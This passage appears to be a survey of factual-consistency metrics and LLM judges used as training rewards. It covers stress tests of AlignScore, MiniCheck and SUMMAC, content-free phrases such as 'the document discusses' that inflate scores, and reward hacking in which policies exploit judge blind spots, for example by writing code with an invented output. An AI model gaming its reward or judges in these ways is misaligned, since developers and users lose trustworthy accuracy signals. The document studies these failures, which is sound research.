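SCALE and SUMMAC use different language models, so the gap between them doesn't prove that larger chunks help. Lattimer and colleagues tested this better by keeping the model fixed and varying the chunk size. Accuracy rose steeply until chunks reached about 1,000 tokens, while running time fell because there were fewer chunks to score.

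A line of dialogue in these scripts averages about 20 tokens, so a 512-token chunk covers roughly 26 lines. Facts can jointly support a sentence only if they fall within the same chunk, because the metric scores the sentence against each chunk separately and takes the maximum.

### Rewording summaries of long documents

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested whether six metrics' scores stay steady when a summary's wording changes but its facts don't. Four were entailment judges described above: AlignScore, the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck, and the two from *SUMMAC*. The others were BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the source, and UniEval, which treats evaluation as question answering.

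The summaries came from three datasets: one of 260 science fiction stories, with sources averaging about 6,100 tokens; one of 351 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, averaging about 10,800; and one of 100 computer science questions whose answers draw on several papers, averaging about 14,700.

Since most of the metrics can't read sources of this length, Mujahid and colleagues used retrieval-based scoring. For each summary sentence, they retrieved the K source sentences with the most similar embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). They extended each one by w sentences on either side, so with w = 2 a passage normally has five sentences. The score of a summary S with m sentences is then

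score(S) = (1/m) · Σⱼ max over k = 1…K of M(sⱼ, pⱼₖ)

Here M is the metric, sⱼ is the j-th summary sentence and pⱼₖ is the k-th passage retrieved for it. The formula combines a maximum and a mean as in *SUMMAC*, but uses retrieved passages in place of single sentences. MiniCheck, which has a 32,000-token window, received full documents in the tests of edited summaries.

GPT-4o produced seven edited versions of every summary. It paraphrased the text, simplified its sentences, replaced words with synonyms, reduced the vocabulary, introduced logically equivalent negations, shortened the text, or inserted an unrelated sentence from the source. The average scores moved most on the legal summaries:

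| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | Synonyms | Reduced vocabulary | Negated | Shortened | Added source sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| SUMMAC, maximum and mean | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| SUMMAC, learned | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
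| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Paraphrasing alone lowered AlignScore by 0.14 and the learned SUMMAC judge's score by 0.12, but barely changed MiniCheck's. On the other two datasets, the only rewording other than negation that changed an average score by more than 0.04 was shortening the science fiction summaries, which lowered AlignScore from 0.18 to 0.11. Scores for individual summaries changed more than these averages suggest, because increases and decreases partly cancelled out.

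Adding the source sentence raised most scores, and averaging accounts for much of the rise. Legal summaries average 4.2 sentences, with a mean sentence score of 0.38. If the copied sentence scores 1, the new average should be (4.2 × 0.38 + 1) ÷ 5.2, or 0.50, and the measured score was 0.48. Science fiction summaries average 12.5 sentences, and the same calculation predicts a rise from 0.13 to 0.19, which is what Mujahid and colleagues measured. Padding therefore raises the scores of real summaries too, and other kinds of added phrases can do the same.

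Negation produced the largest score drops. Mujahid and colleagues count these as failures by MiniCheck and UniEval, but the edits may have changed the meaning of the summaries. An NLI model comparing the edited summaries with the originals labelled between 54% and 68% of the negated sentences as contradictions, against about 5% or less for every other edit. They argue that a model working sentence by sentence may miss an equivalence that holds across the summary. Their printed example suggests instead that the contradictions are real. The original states that certain neural solvers "learn from observations of fluid dynamics", and the supposedly equivalent version states that they do not. A judge should give that version a low score. If many of the negated summaries are like this one, the more worrying result is that AlignScore's average on science fiction rose after negation, from 0.18 to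 0.20.

Wider passages raised most scores. On the legal summaries, AlignScore rose from 0.36 to 0.64 and MiniCheck from 0.47 to 0.60 when w increased from 0 to 2, while the *SUMMAC* judges gained at most 0.03. MiniCheck scored higher still with full documents, averaging 0.84. Higher scores aren't necessarily more accurate, though. The study had no human labels for these summaries, and a longer passage could also make an unsupported sentence look supported.

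Mujahid and colleagues then sorted the summary sentences by their average similarity to all the sentences in the source. A sentence that resembles many parts of a judgment or story is usually broad and condenses a lot of text. On the legal and science fiction summaries, scores fell as this similarity rose, most sharply for AlignScore and BARTScore. The computer science answers showed the opposite trend, perhaps because several papers repeat the same finding and any one of them can support it. Without human labels, we can't rule out that broad sentences are wrong more often. But we would expect this decline from a formula that accepts evidence from only one passage at a time.

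### Two passages, each supporting half a claim

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of this problem. A company's policy states that a promotional extension applies only to the free trial, that only new users are eligible, and that they must verify their identity. Two sentences later, it states, "Eligible users may request one promotional extension of seven days." An answer correctly combines these rules to say that verified new users can get a single seven-day extension of the free trial.

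Yu and colleagues divided the policy into overlapping chunks of two sentences. No chunk contained enough evidence, so the local label was "not in context". The label changed to "entailed" only after a judge had read the full text. With invented probabilities, retrieval-based scoring would treat the answer like this:

| Statement | Passage on eligibility | Passage on the extension | Maximum | Both passages together |
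|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified new users can get one seven-day extension of the free trial. | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Eligible users may request one seven-day promotional extension. | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The first statement is correct and more informative for the user, but it scores 0.12, while the second, which nearly copies one source sentence, scores 0.99.

Splitting the first statement would help, since one passage supports the part about who is eligible and the other supports the part about the length. It wouldn't help with a claim that can't be split. If one passage shows that an employee joined in 2003 and another shows that she left in 2015, neither alone supports the claim that she stayed for twelve years.

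RT4CHART's remedy is to check each claim against chunks of the source and then against the full text. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, most of the improvement came from the first step, and the second helped only on some datasets.

### Judges with long context windows

Current language models can read a whole contract or novel at once, so there is no need to cut the source or retrieve passages from it. The usual leaderboard, LLM-AggreFact, does little to test whether they can also combine evidence from different parts of a source. For *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning on the leaderboard's development examples. Most of the 24,100 explanations they kept matched a claim to a passage, and few combined several sentences. The main exception was the set of news summaries on which the leading judges also score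 poorly. About half of the cases in that set required combining information. They kept only explanations that led to the correct label, which may have removed some of the harder cases.

*LongNovel*, a benchmark from August 2026, tests long sources directly. A judge reads between 16,000 and 100,000 tokens of fiction and decides whether a summary contains errors. Some of the errors arose naturally in model-written summaries, while language models inserted others into human-written ones. Balanced accuracy, in per cent, was as follows in *LongNovel* (2026):

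| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8 | 60.8 | 53.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on the benchmark's training data | 77.3 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 76.0 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 50.0 | 39.2 | 42.0 | 31.0 |

Scores can fall below 50% because invalid outputs counted as errors. The margins of error at the two longest lengths are seven to nine points, so GPT-5.2's drop at 100,000 tokens could be chance. DeepSeek-v4-flash showed no decline, and fine-tuning made a small model nearly as good. Length alone is therefore no longer a barrier for the best judges, and the test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026. But even DeepSeek-v4-flash misjudged about one summary in six, and some of the errors listed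 in the paper are relevant to fusion. Models often failed to connect a series of actions or lines of dialogue with a correct general description of them. They also rejected accurate summaries because the wording had changed.

A judge's score on long texts also depends on its prompt and on how much of the source it receives. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), GPT-5 had to identify false claims about scientific studies. With detailed instructions, it recognized 74.6% of them when it had the full study and 69.0% when it had only selected passages. With a shorter prompt, it recognized 32.5% with the full study and 42.5% with selected passages. Qwen3-32B did best with selected passages.

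Retrieval can still compete with reading the full source when a claim closely follows that source. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) extracted 500 claims from scientific papers, so the papers supported every claim by construction. OpenAI's o4-mini accepted 86.6% of the claims when it read the full paper and 90.4% when it read passages from the best retrieval system.

A judge can still reach the wrong verdict after the evidence is found. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) traced 62 errors on claims for which evidence existed. In 56 of them, the judge had all the reference evidence, so better retrieval would have corrected few of the errors. The most common mistake was to abstain when the evidence was decisive.

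The results are worse for reward models, which compare or rank answers and supply the scores for training. In *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), four such models, two of them with 70 billion parameters, did well on contexts of under 1,000 tokens. By 4,000 tokens, all four chose the better of two answers less than half the time. The benchmark may be partly responsible, because it used automatic scores such as ROUGE to decide which answer was better, and some of the failures were formatting errors. Still, a judge with a 128,000-token window isn't necessarily a reliable source of reward at that length.

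### Why the reward may favour copying

Suppose GRPO samples four answers about the free trial. Two combine the passages and score 0.12, and two are near-copies that score 0.99. The mean is 0.555 and the standard deviation is 0.435, so the combined answers get an advantage of −1 and the near-copies get +1. The update makes copying more likely, although all four answers are correct.

A better judge wouldn't necessarily solve this. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so scores of 0.90 for the combined answers and 0.95 for the copies would have the same effect. A small but consistent preference for the source's wording is enough to reward copying, unless larger differences between the answers outweigh it.

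This is a prediction, because none of the experiments above trained a model on such a reward. The prediction is strongest for judges that score one passage at a time. EvidenceRL, a method for training models with an entailment reward, also compares answers with one source at a time. The prediction is weaker for judges that read the full document. MiniCheck scored the paraphrased legal summaries at 0.85 and the originals at 0.84, so on average its scores would not reward a policy for avoiding paraphrase.

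Models already tend to copy from long sources without any such reward, as *LongReward* (2024) notes. Its method trains models on long contexts with scores from a language model, and it checks whole sentences instead of atomic facts partly because of this tendency. It also gives separate scores for helpfulness, logic and completeness. To score completeness, the judge extracts the information relevant to the question from each 4,096-token chunk of the source. An answer that copied the sentence about the extension but left out who is eligible would lose points for completeness, so the total reward could still favour the fuller answer.

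## Edits that change the score but not the facts

A judge's score can depend on things other than whether the source supports the text, such as whether the text copies the source's wording. Researchers test for this by editing a text and comparing the scores before and after. Rewriting "An earthquake struck near Lucca" as "There was an earthquake close to Lucca" shouldn't affect the score, because the facts stay the same, but replacing Lucca with Pisa should lower it.

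Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define two measures of how a judge responds to edits. Invariance is the share of harmless edits that leave the judge's verdict unchanged, and sensitivity is the share of meaning-changing edits that change the verdict. Neither number means much alone, because a judge that passes every text scores 1 on invariance and 0 on sensitivity, while a judge that reverses its verdict after every edit scores 0 on invariance and 1 on sensitivity. Most tests of prompted judges have nevertheless measured only invariance.

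Both failures matter more when the score becomes a reward, because the score is then the policy's only feedback on its answers. If two answers state the same facts but score differently, GRPO reinforces the wording of the higher-scoring one, as with the near-copies of the free-trial policy. If one answer is right and the other contains an error that the judge misses, so that both score 0.80, both advantages are zero and training does nothing to discourage the error. If the reward also includes another term, for example a bonus for a confident style, that bonus alone determines which answer becomes more likely.

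### Planted errors

The first systematic tests mostly looked for errors that left the score unchanged. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) inserted up to three errors into each human-written summary and checked whether the scores of ten metrics fell as the errors accumulated. Some edits swapped a name or a pronoun, for instance calling Leo Varadkar Canadian instead of Irish. Others negated a verb or replaced an adjective with its opposite. The ten metrics included ROUGE and metrics that generate questions and compare the answers, but no entailment judge.

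Wrong names lowered the scores far more than other errors did. On one-sentence BBC summaries, the average score of one question-based metric fell from 27.9 to 15.8 after three rounds of name and pronoun swaps, but only to 26.1 after three rounds of negations and opposites. The version of ROUGE that counts single shared words rose slightly, from 10.6 to 10.9, as negations and opposites accumulated. The editing rules produced more name errors per summary (1.6) than other errors (1.3), but that difference is too small to explain the gap in scores.

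Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, made similar edits and tested six metrics, five of them entailment judges. They replaced words with antonyms, changed numbers, swapped names and cut subordinate clauses. On the 503 hand-labelled examples from Kryściński and colleagues, FactCC was right 86% of the time before any edits. It caught only 13% of the correct summaries that antonyms had made incorrect, while the other five metrics caught between 17% and 46%. FactCC was right 87% of the time after name swaps, presumably because its training examples had included them.

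Training on edited examples closed much of the gap. Chen, Liu and Qiu retrained FactCC on half of its original data, once with and once without about 35,000 extra examples made with their editing rules. The extra examples raised the share of antonym errors it caught from 9% to 80%, while its accuracy on unedited examples stayed at 88%. But the same rules produced the test edits, so it is unclear how well the retrained judge would handle new kinds of errors. This matters for reinforcement learning because a policy in training can make errors that the rules don't cover.

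### How far surface features go

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested six newer metrics for both failures: the learned judge from *SUMMAC*, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval, the question-based metric QuestEval, and GPT-4o-mini prompted to score a summary's consistency with its source.

They began by asking how well one could predict the human labels without comparing meanings at all. For this they trained a small neural network on six surface features of each source and summary:

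- how many word pairs the two texts share
- how many of the summary's names appear in the source
- how similar their sentence embeddings are
- how many of the summary's words are new
- how many of its sentences are new
- how much shorter the summary is

They then ran the network on other datasets and sorted the examples by its performance. Examples it labelled correctly with high confidence counted as easy, those it labelled incorrectly with high confidence as hard, and those it labelled with low confidence, correctly or not, as medium. A faulty summary that repeats the article almost word for word, like the one about Malcolm Fraser's house, would probably count as hard.

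All six metrics did best on the easy examples and considerably worse on the hard ones. Performance dropped sharply for QuestEval and the *SUMMAC* judge, and declined less for UniEval, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini. Ramprasad and Wallace conclude that the metrics may rely on superficial cues.

Some decline was inevitable, however. Shared wording is real evidence of support, so any metric that uses it will do worse on examples chosen because shared wording misleads. Examples that humans mislabeled also tend to end up in the hard group, since the network often confidently predicts the correct label and is marked wrong. The test is therefore good evidence that judges use surface cues, but it can't show how much they rely on them.

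Even moderate dependence is a concern in a reward, because the policy controls all six features. It can reuse the source's word pairs and names, avoid new words and change the length of its output without making any claim more accurate.

### Corrections and harmless rewrites

The next test compared the two kinds of edit directly. Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries from GenAudit, a dataset in which human annotators had corrected an error in each summary, changing as little as possible. A good judge should give the corrected version a higher score.

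They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite the faulty summaries in eight ways meant to preserve the facts. Mujahid and colleagues later used seven of these edits, including paraphrasing, equivalent negation and adding an irrelevant sentence from the source, on summaries of long documents. The eighth reordered the sentences. Since the original error was still there, the rewritten summaries should have scored about the same as before.

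Several metrics responded more to the harmless rewrites than to the corrections. Human corrections to the summary didn't meaningfully improve the scores from QuestEval or the *SUMMAC* judge. Adding an irrelevant source sentence raised the score on every metric except QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini, often by at least as much as a real correction did. A policy rewarded by these metrics would gain as much from copying in an unrelated sentence as from fixing the mistake.

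MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to summaries that were reworded with a negation but kept the same meaning. For example, one summary stated that an author had mistakenly believed a test was on a certain day, and the rewrite stated that the author hadn't realized the test was not on that day. Because the two mean the same thing, the lower scores are clearer evidence of failure than the results for negations in the long-document study, where some negations reversed the meaning.

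Ramprasad and Wallace only spot-checked the rewrites, and edits meant to be harmless can change a claim's meaning more often than one might expect. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, a language model padded scientific claims with filler, and three annotators compared the versions. In the first batch of 46, the majority judged that 67% of the padded claims asserted more than the originals. Filler such as "as is well known" adds a claim about how established a finding is. The annotators also disagreed about whether explaining a term more fully changes a claim. Some of the score changes that Ramprasad and Wallace measured may therefore be justified. Unsupported additions can't explain the score changes from adding source sentences, though, because those sentences are supported by the source and leave the error in place.

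GPT-4o-mini did best on this test. It consistently scored the corrected versions higher, and its scores changed little in response to the other edits, though negation affected them somewhat.

### Phrases without content

If judges respond to surface cues, adding those cues deliberately should raise their scores. To find such cues, Ramprasad and Wallace took the top-scoring fifth of summaries for each metric and looked for word pairs that were unusually common in them. From pairs such as "the document" and "document discusses", they made a fragment, "the document discusses", and a full sentence, "The summary entails the information the document discusses", which varied slightly between metrics.

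Neither phrase conveys anything about the source. When Ramprasad and Wallace replaced a summary with just a phrase, the *SUMMAC* judge, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scored it more than 0.2 higher on average than the real summary. Adding a phrase to the end of the real summary raised the score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as the human corrections did. This gain was often larger than the score difference between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller ones, so a weak summarizer could outscore a strong one by ending every summary with the same phrase.

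Individual cases can be far more extreme. Ramprasad and Wallace chose the following examples for effect and say so:

| Metric | Topic of the statement | Statement alone | Phrase alone | Statement and phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | UK release date of the PlayStation 4 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| SUMMAC, learned | People in critical condition | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | Benefits of a text-encoding method | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
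| MiniCheck | "Structural memory" in water | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score is almost exactly the average of the two separate scores. For AlignScore and the *SUMMAC* judge it is well above the average, so averaging doesn't explain the whole effect. The underlying problem in all four cases is that the metric gives a score near 1 to a phrase with nothing to check. Ramprasad and Wallace recommend giving more weight to a summary's main content, which would reduce the gain from adding filler.

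Such a phrase would also be easier for a policy to learn than accuracy. Correcting an error requires checking a particular sentence against its source to find what is wrong. A stock phrase works on every prompt, so rewarding it on one document makes it more likely on all the others.

### Are such edits a fair test?

One objection is that nobody built these judges to score such text. Real summarizers don't end their summaries by declaring that the document entails them, and a model's behaviour on unusual input may reveal little about its ordinary accuracy. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that developers present these metrics as suited to any pair of source and summary. If so, it is hard to say which input would count as unusual.

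The objection has some force when researchers use metrics to compare existing summarizers, because the judge's bias toward a phrase won't affect the ranking if no system uses it. But reinforcement learning trains a policy to raise its score. An odd phrase that appears in one answer in a thousand barely affects a judge's accuracy on a benchmark, yet if it earns a higher reward each time it appears, training will make it more common.

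Ramprasad and Wallace found their phrases through a crude version of this process. They gathered high-scoring texts, identified what those texts had in common and produced more of it. They started from ordinary summaries, so the word pairs already occurred in normal input even though the finished phrases didn't.

A policy can only learn from what it samples, and a KL penalty discourages very unusual text, so a trained model might never produce these exact phrases, but it may still find others. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), without anyone planting an edit, a policy drifted during training towards answers with almost no content that a prompted language model kept marking as correct.

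### What the judge already knows

The added phrases barely changed GPT-4o-mini's scores either, making it the most robust of the six metrics. But a language model's knowledge of the world can interfere when it checks a text against one particular source.

Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with ConflictBank, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia. Each claim comes with a false variant and an altered article that supports the false variant. An altered article might place the Eiffel Tower in Lyon. A metric should then score "The Eiffel Tower is in Lyon" higher than "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", because only the first claim is grounded in that article.

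GPT-4o-mini usually gave the supported statement the higher score, but when the article was false it scored the unsupported statement higher in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the article was accurate. The difference between the two scores was also significantly smaller for false articles. The altered articles may also have stated their evidence less clearly, which would explain part of the effect. Even so, the errors favored statements that are true but unsupported, as we would expect if the model relied on prior knowledge.

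Other tests found effects much larger than 3%. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked 13 language models to grade answers to factual questions against a reference answer. They then replaced the reference with a wrong one and added answers that matched it. The models' task was still to check for a match, so their accuracy shouldn't have changed.

GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than guessing, when the reference was a randomly chosen wrong answer. The judges' most common error was rejecting answers that matched the reference. When Lee and colleagues chose references that contradicted the dataset but agreed with the judge's own answer, the drop almost disappeared, so the judges could follow the instructions when the reference didn't conflict with their own answers. The problem was worse for well-known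 people and for facts that never change.

Larger models weren't consistently better, and prompting didn't solve the problem. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. Newer reasoning models did much better. A version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason before answering scored 85.2% with the wrong references, compared with 49.3% for the ordinary version. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets.

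GPT-5's result may not carry over to longer sources. In *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), models had to answer questions from a passage and ignore what they already knew. GPT-5.2 did about 31 points worse when the passage contradicted its knowledge with an implausible claim than when the passage agreed with what it knew, the largest drop among the six models tested. One implausible passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. Such conflicts made little difference when the models only had to copy out a sentence that answered the question.

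Checking a claim against a document takes more interpretation than matching an answer to a short reference, which is closer to copying. A strong judge is therefore probably more prone to this error when checking groundedness than GPT-5's scores suggest, though neither study tested groundedness checking directly.

How much it matters if a judge overrides the source depends on what the reward is for. If a developer wants true answers and the source contains a mistake, overriding it may help. But if the source is newer than the judge's training data, the judge may reject a correct report of a recent change and reward the outdated fact. And a developer who wants a faithful summary of a novel, or of an argument the judge would dispute, needs a judge that keeps to the text.

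### Do newer judges notice what changed?

Judges stronger than GPT-4o-mini, which was a small model even in 2024, are not uniformly reliable. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and models from the Claude 4.5 family, on tasks such as grading school essays and recognizing harmful content. None did well throughout. Changes in spacing and indentation reduced the judges' reliability more than paraphrasing did on two of the three tasks that included both kinds of edit.

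Dev and colleagues also edited 16 records of AI agents at work so that the agents broke a rule. Three of the judges each missed two violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 missed five. The samples are small, often only ten texts per test, and none of the tasks involved groundedness, so the results suggest that groundedness judges may make similar errors but can't establish how often.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* offers firmer evidence, because people checked every edit. Seven language models judged whether a claim went further than its evidence. A language model edited the claims, and three annotators labelled the results without knowing which version was the original. The study used only edits whose effect the majority confirmed, 246 that made a claim too strong or too broad and 96 that changed nothing important. For each kind of edit, the judges changed their verdicts this often:

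| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Extends the claim to a new field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Strengthens a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Removes a condition | Yes | 37.9% |
| Turns one observation into a general rule | Yes | 35.8% |
| Widens the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Adds an intensifier | Yes | 23.5% |
| Removes a hedge | Yes | 21.0% |
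| Reorders clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Changes the register | No | 5.3% |
| Changes the format | No | 2.9% |

Averaged over the seven judges, invariance to harmless edits was 0.945, but sensitivity to changes that mattered was only 0.319, meaning the judges missed about two-thirds of them. Testing only harmless edits would not have revealed this. All seven judges detected broader claims more often than more confident ones, by an average of 12 percentage points.

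The judges' low sensitivity is partly due to how the study tested them. Deciding whether a claim overreaches requires a finer distinction than deciding whether the source supports it at all, so judges may do better on plainly false statements. The study also used a cut-off to turn each judge's grade into a verdict, so a slightly lower grade counted as no change unless it crossed the cut-off. A reward based on the grade itself could still reflect the difference, and GRPO would enlarge it.

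The judges most often missed dropped hedges and added intensifiers, and a policy could easily learn to make both edits. If a source reports that a method "may improve" forecasts, an answer can drop "may" or add "substantially" and usually get the same verdict. The judge therefore gives the policy little incentive to express the source's uncertainty, and if other parts of the reward favor confident answers, training would push the policy to leave it out.

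## How training exploits a judge's errors

Two judges can do equally well on a fixed test set and still produce very different policies. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small language models to reproduce the quality scores that a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, gave to answers to everyday instructions. They then used each small judge as a reward and had the larger model score the resulting policies. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the larger model, one judge reached 86.0 and another 85.9. Policies trained against the first earned high rewards from it but poor scores from the larger model. Policies trained against the second earned high scores from both, although the larger model's scores turned out to be wrong. A third judge reached 89.7, but training against it also led to reward hacking.

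A reward model's test-set accuracy gives some indication of how well it will work in practice. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on preference labels deliberately corrupted to different degrees, and treated each model in turn as the true reward. More accurate reward models tended to give better results, with a rank correlation of 0.75 when the model only picked the best of several finished answers and 0.61 when it supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. But policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy often differed a lot. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, also predict well how a model performs at picking finished answers, while training results depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family.

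One reason, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that during training the reward model scores only the current policy's answers, which can look quite unlike the benchmark's. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a case in which the share of wrong answers that a judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger. That study compared different models rather than following one through training.

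### Random and systematic errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random from systematic judging errors. A random error occurs with a probability that depends only on whether the answer is correct. A systematic error depends on a property of the prompt or the answer, such as a keyword or a format, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid it.

Random errors weaken the reward signal, but correct answers still earn more on average as long as the judge passes them more often than wrong ones. If a judge passes correct answers with probability T and wrong ones with probability F, a correct answer earns T − F more on average, which equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. With the 74.4% balanced accuracy from *SUMMAC*, this advantage would be 0.488, about half of what a perfect judge would give.

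Experiments mostly support this. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, the researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of a set of maths questions, and the policy still improved from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. In another study, with a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, random flips lowered final accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) bases its optimistic conclusion on similar tests on code, but warns that its controlled experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots".

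Egashira and colleagues trained policies to add and subtract long decimals using a deliberately faulty checker, which accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. With a correct checker, accuracy reached 85.6%, according to Gupta and Joshi's review. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to start its answers with it but still calculated mostly correctly, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

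The result depended largely on how often the word appeared before training and whether answers containing it tended to be right. The checker's initial error rate predicted the result poorly. Training with a checker that accepted near misses both above and below the right number led to a plateau. A checker that accepted them on only one side made fewer mistakes at first, but the policies trained with it ended up worse.

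False rejections did less harm in these tests. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one policy learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual. Switching languages loses nothing in arithmetic, because the number is the same in any language. An entailment judge that rejects accurate paraphrases makes a comparable error, but a policy gets around it by copying the source, so the reader gets copied text instead of a paraphrase.

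Systematic errors can arise by accident. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

### How much an accepted draft is worth

Suppose a policy writes 10,000 drafts, 40% of them accurate, and the judge is right 74.4% of the time on accurate and inaccurate drafts alike. The policy then finds a style that gets inaccurate drafts accepted as often as accurate ones:

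| | Accurate drafts accepted | Inaccurate drafts accepted | All accepted drafts | Accurate share of accepted drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2,976 of 4,000 | 1,536 of 6,000 | 4,512 | 66% |
| After | 2,976 of 4,000 | 4,464 of 6,000 | 7,440 | 40% |

All the numbers in this example except the 74.4% are invented, but the example shows how misleading a training curve can be. The acceptance rate rises from 45% to 74%, although the policy is no more accurate than before. Acceptance also now provides no information about accuracy, because T − F has fallen to zero.

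Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured something similar with school maths problems. Language models judged solutions without seeing the correct answer, and their verdicts served as the reward, with no KL penalty. These are the results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Judge | Wrong training answers accepted, start → steps 101–150 | Test answers accepted, start → step 150 | Test accuracy, start → step 150 |
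|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% → 47% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% → 86% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% → 99% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 43% → 99% | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

Judges that were better at the start held up better, but even the strongest accepted almost half of the wrong answers by the end. One solution that judge accepted was correct in every step except the last, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

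Flat accuracy alone doesn't prove hacking, because this small policy didn't measurably improve even when Wang rewarded it for truly correct answers. A larger policy did improve under that reward, by about five points, while no judge raised its average accuracy by more than four points at any stage. The falling accuracy under the weaker judges is stronger evidence of hacking.

### Over-optimization

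Best-of-n selection, the simplest way to optimize against a judge, draws n answers from an unchanged policy and uses the judge to choose one. Its effect depends on how the judge chooses. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) distinguishes ranking the answers from accepting or rejecting each one separately.

With accept-or-reject decisions, more drafts help up to a ceiling. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that submits a random accepted draft, and nothing if the judge accepts none. In the example above, the judge accepts 45.12% of drafts, so the chance of submitting an accurate one is

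0.66 × (1 − 0.5488ⁿ)

That gives 30% for one draft, 60% for four and nearly 66% for ten, after which extra drafts barely matter. The result never falls to 40%, because selection doesn't change the drafts. Training can raise the acceptance rate for false drafts, which lowers the ceiling.

Ranking carries an additional risk, because the highest score among thousands of answers may come from an unusual error by the judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this risk in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth (the "gold" reward). They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

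The gold score first rose and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the stage in which a higher proxy reward means a lower true reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

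Here α describes the early gain and β the later loss. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. The KL divergence from the initial policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 0.64 for the best of four answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

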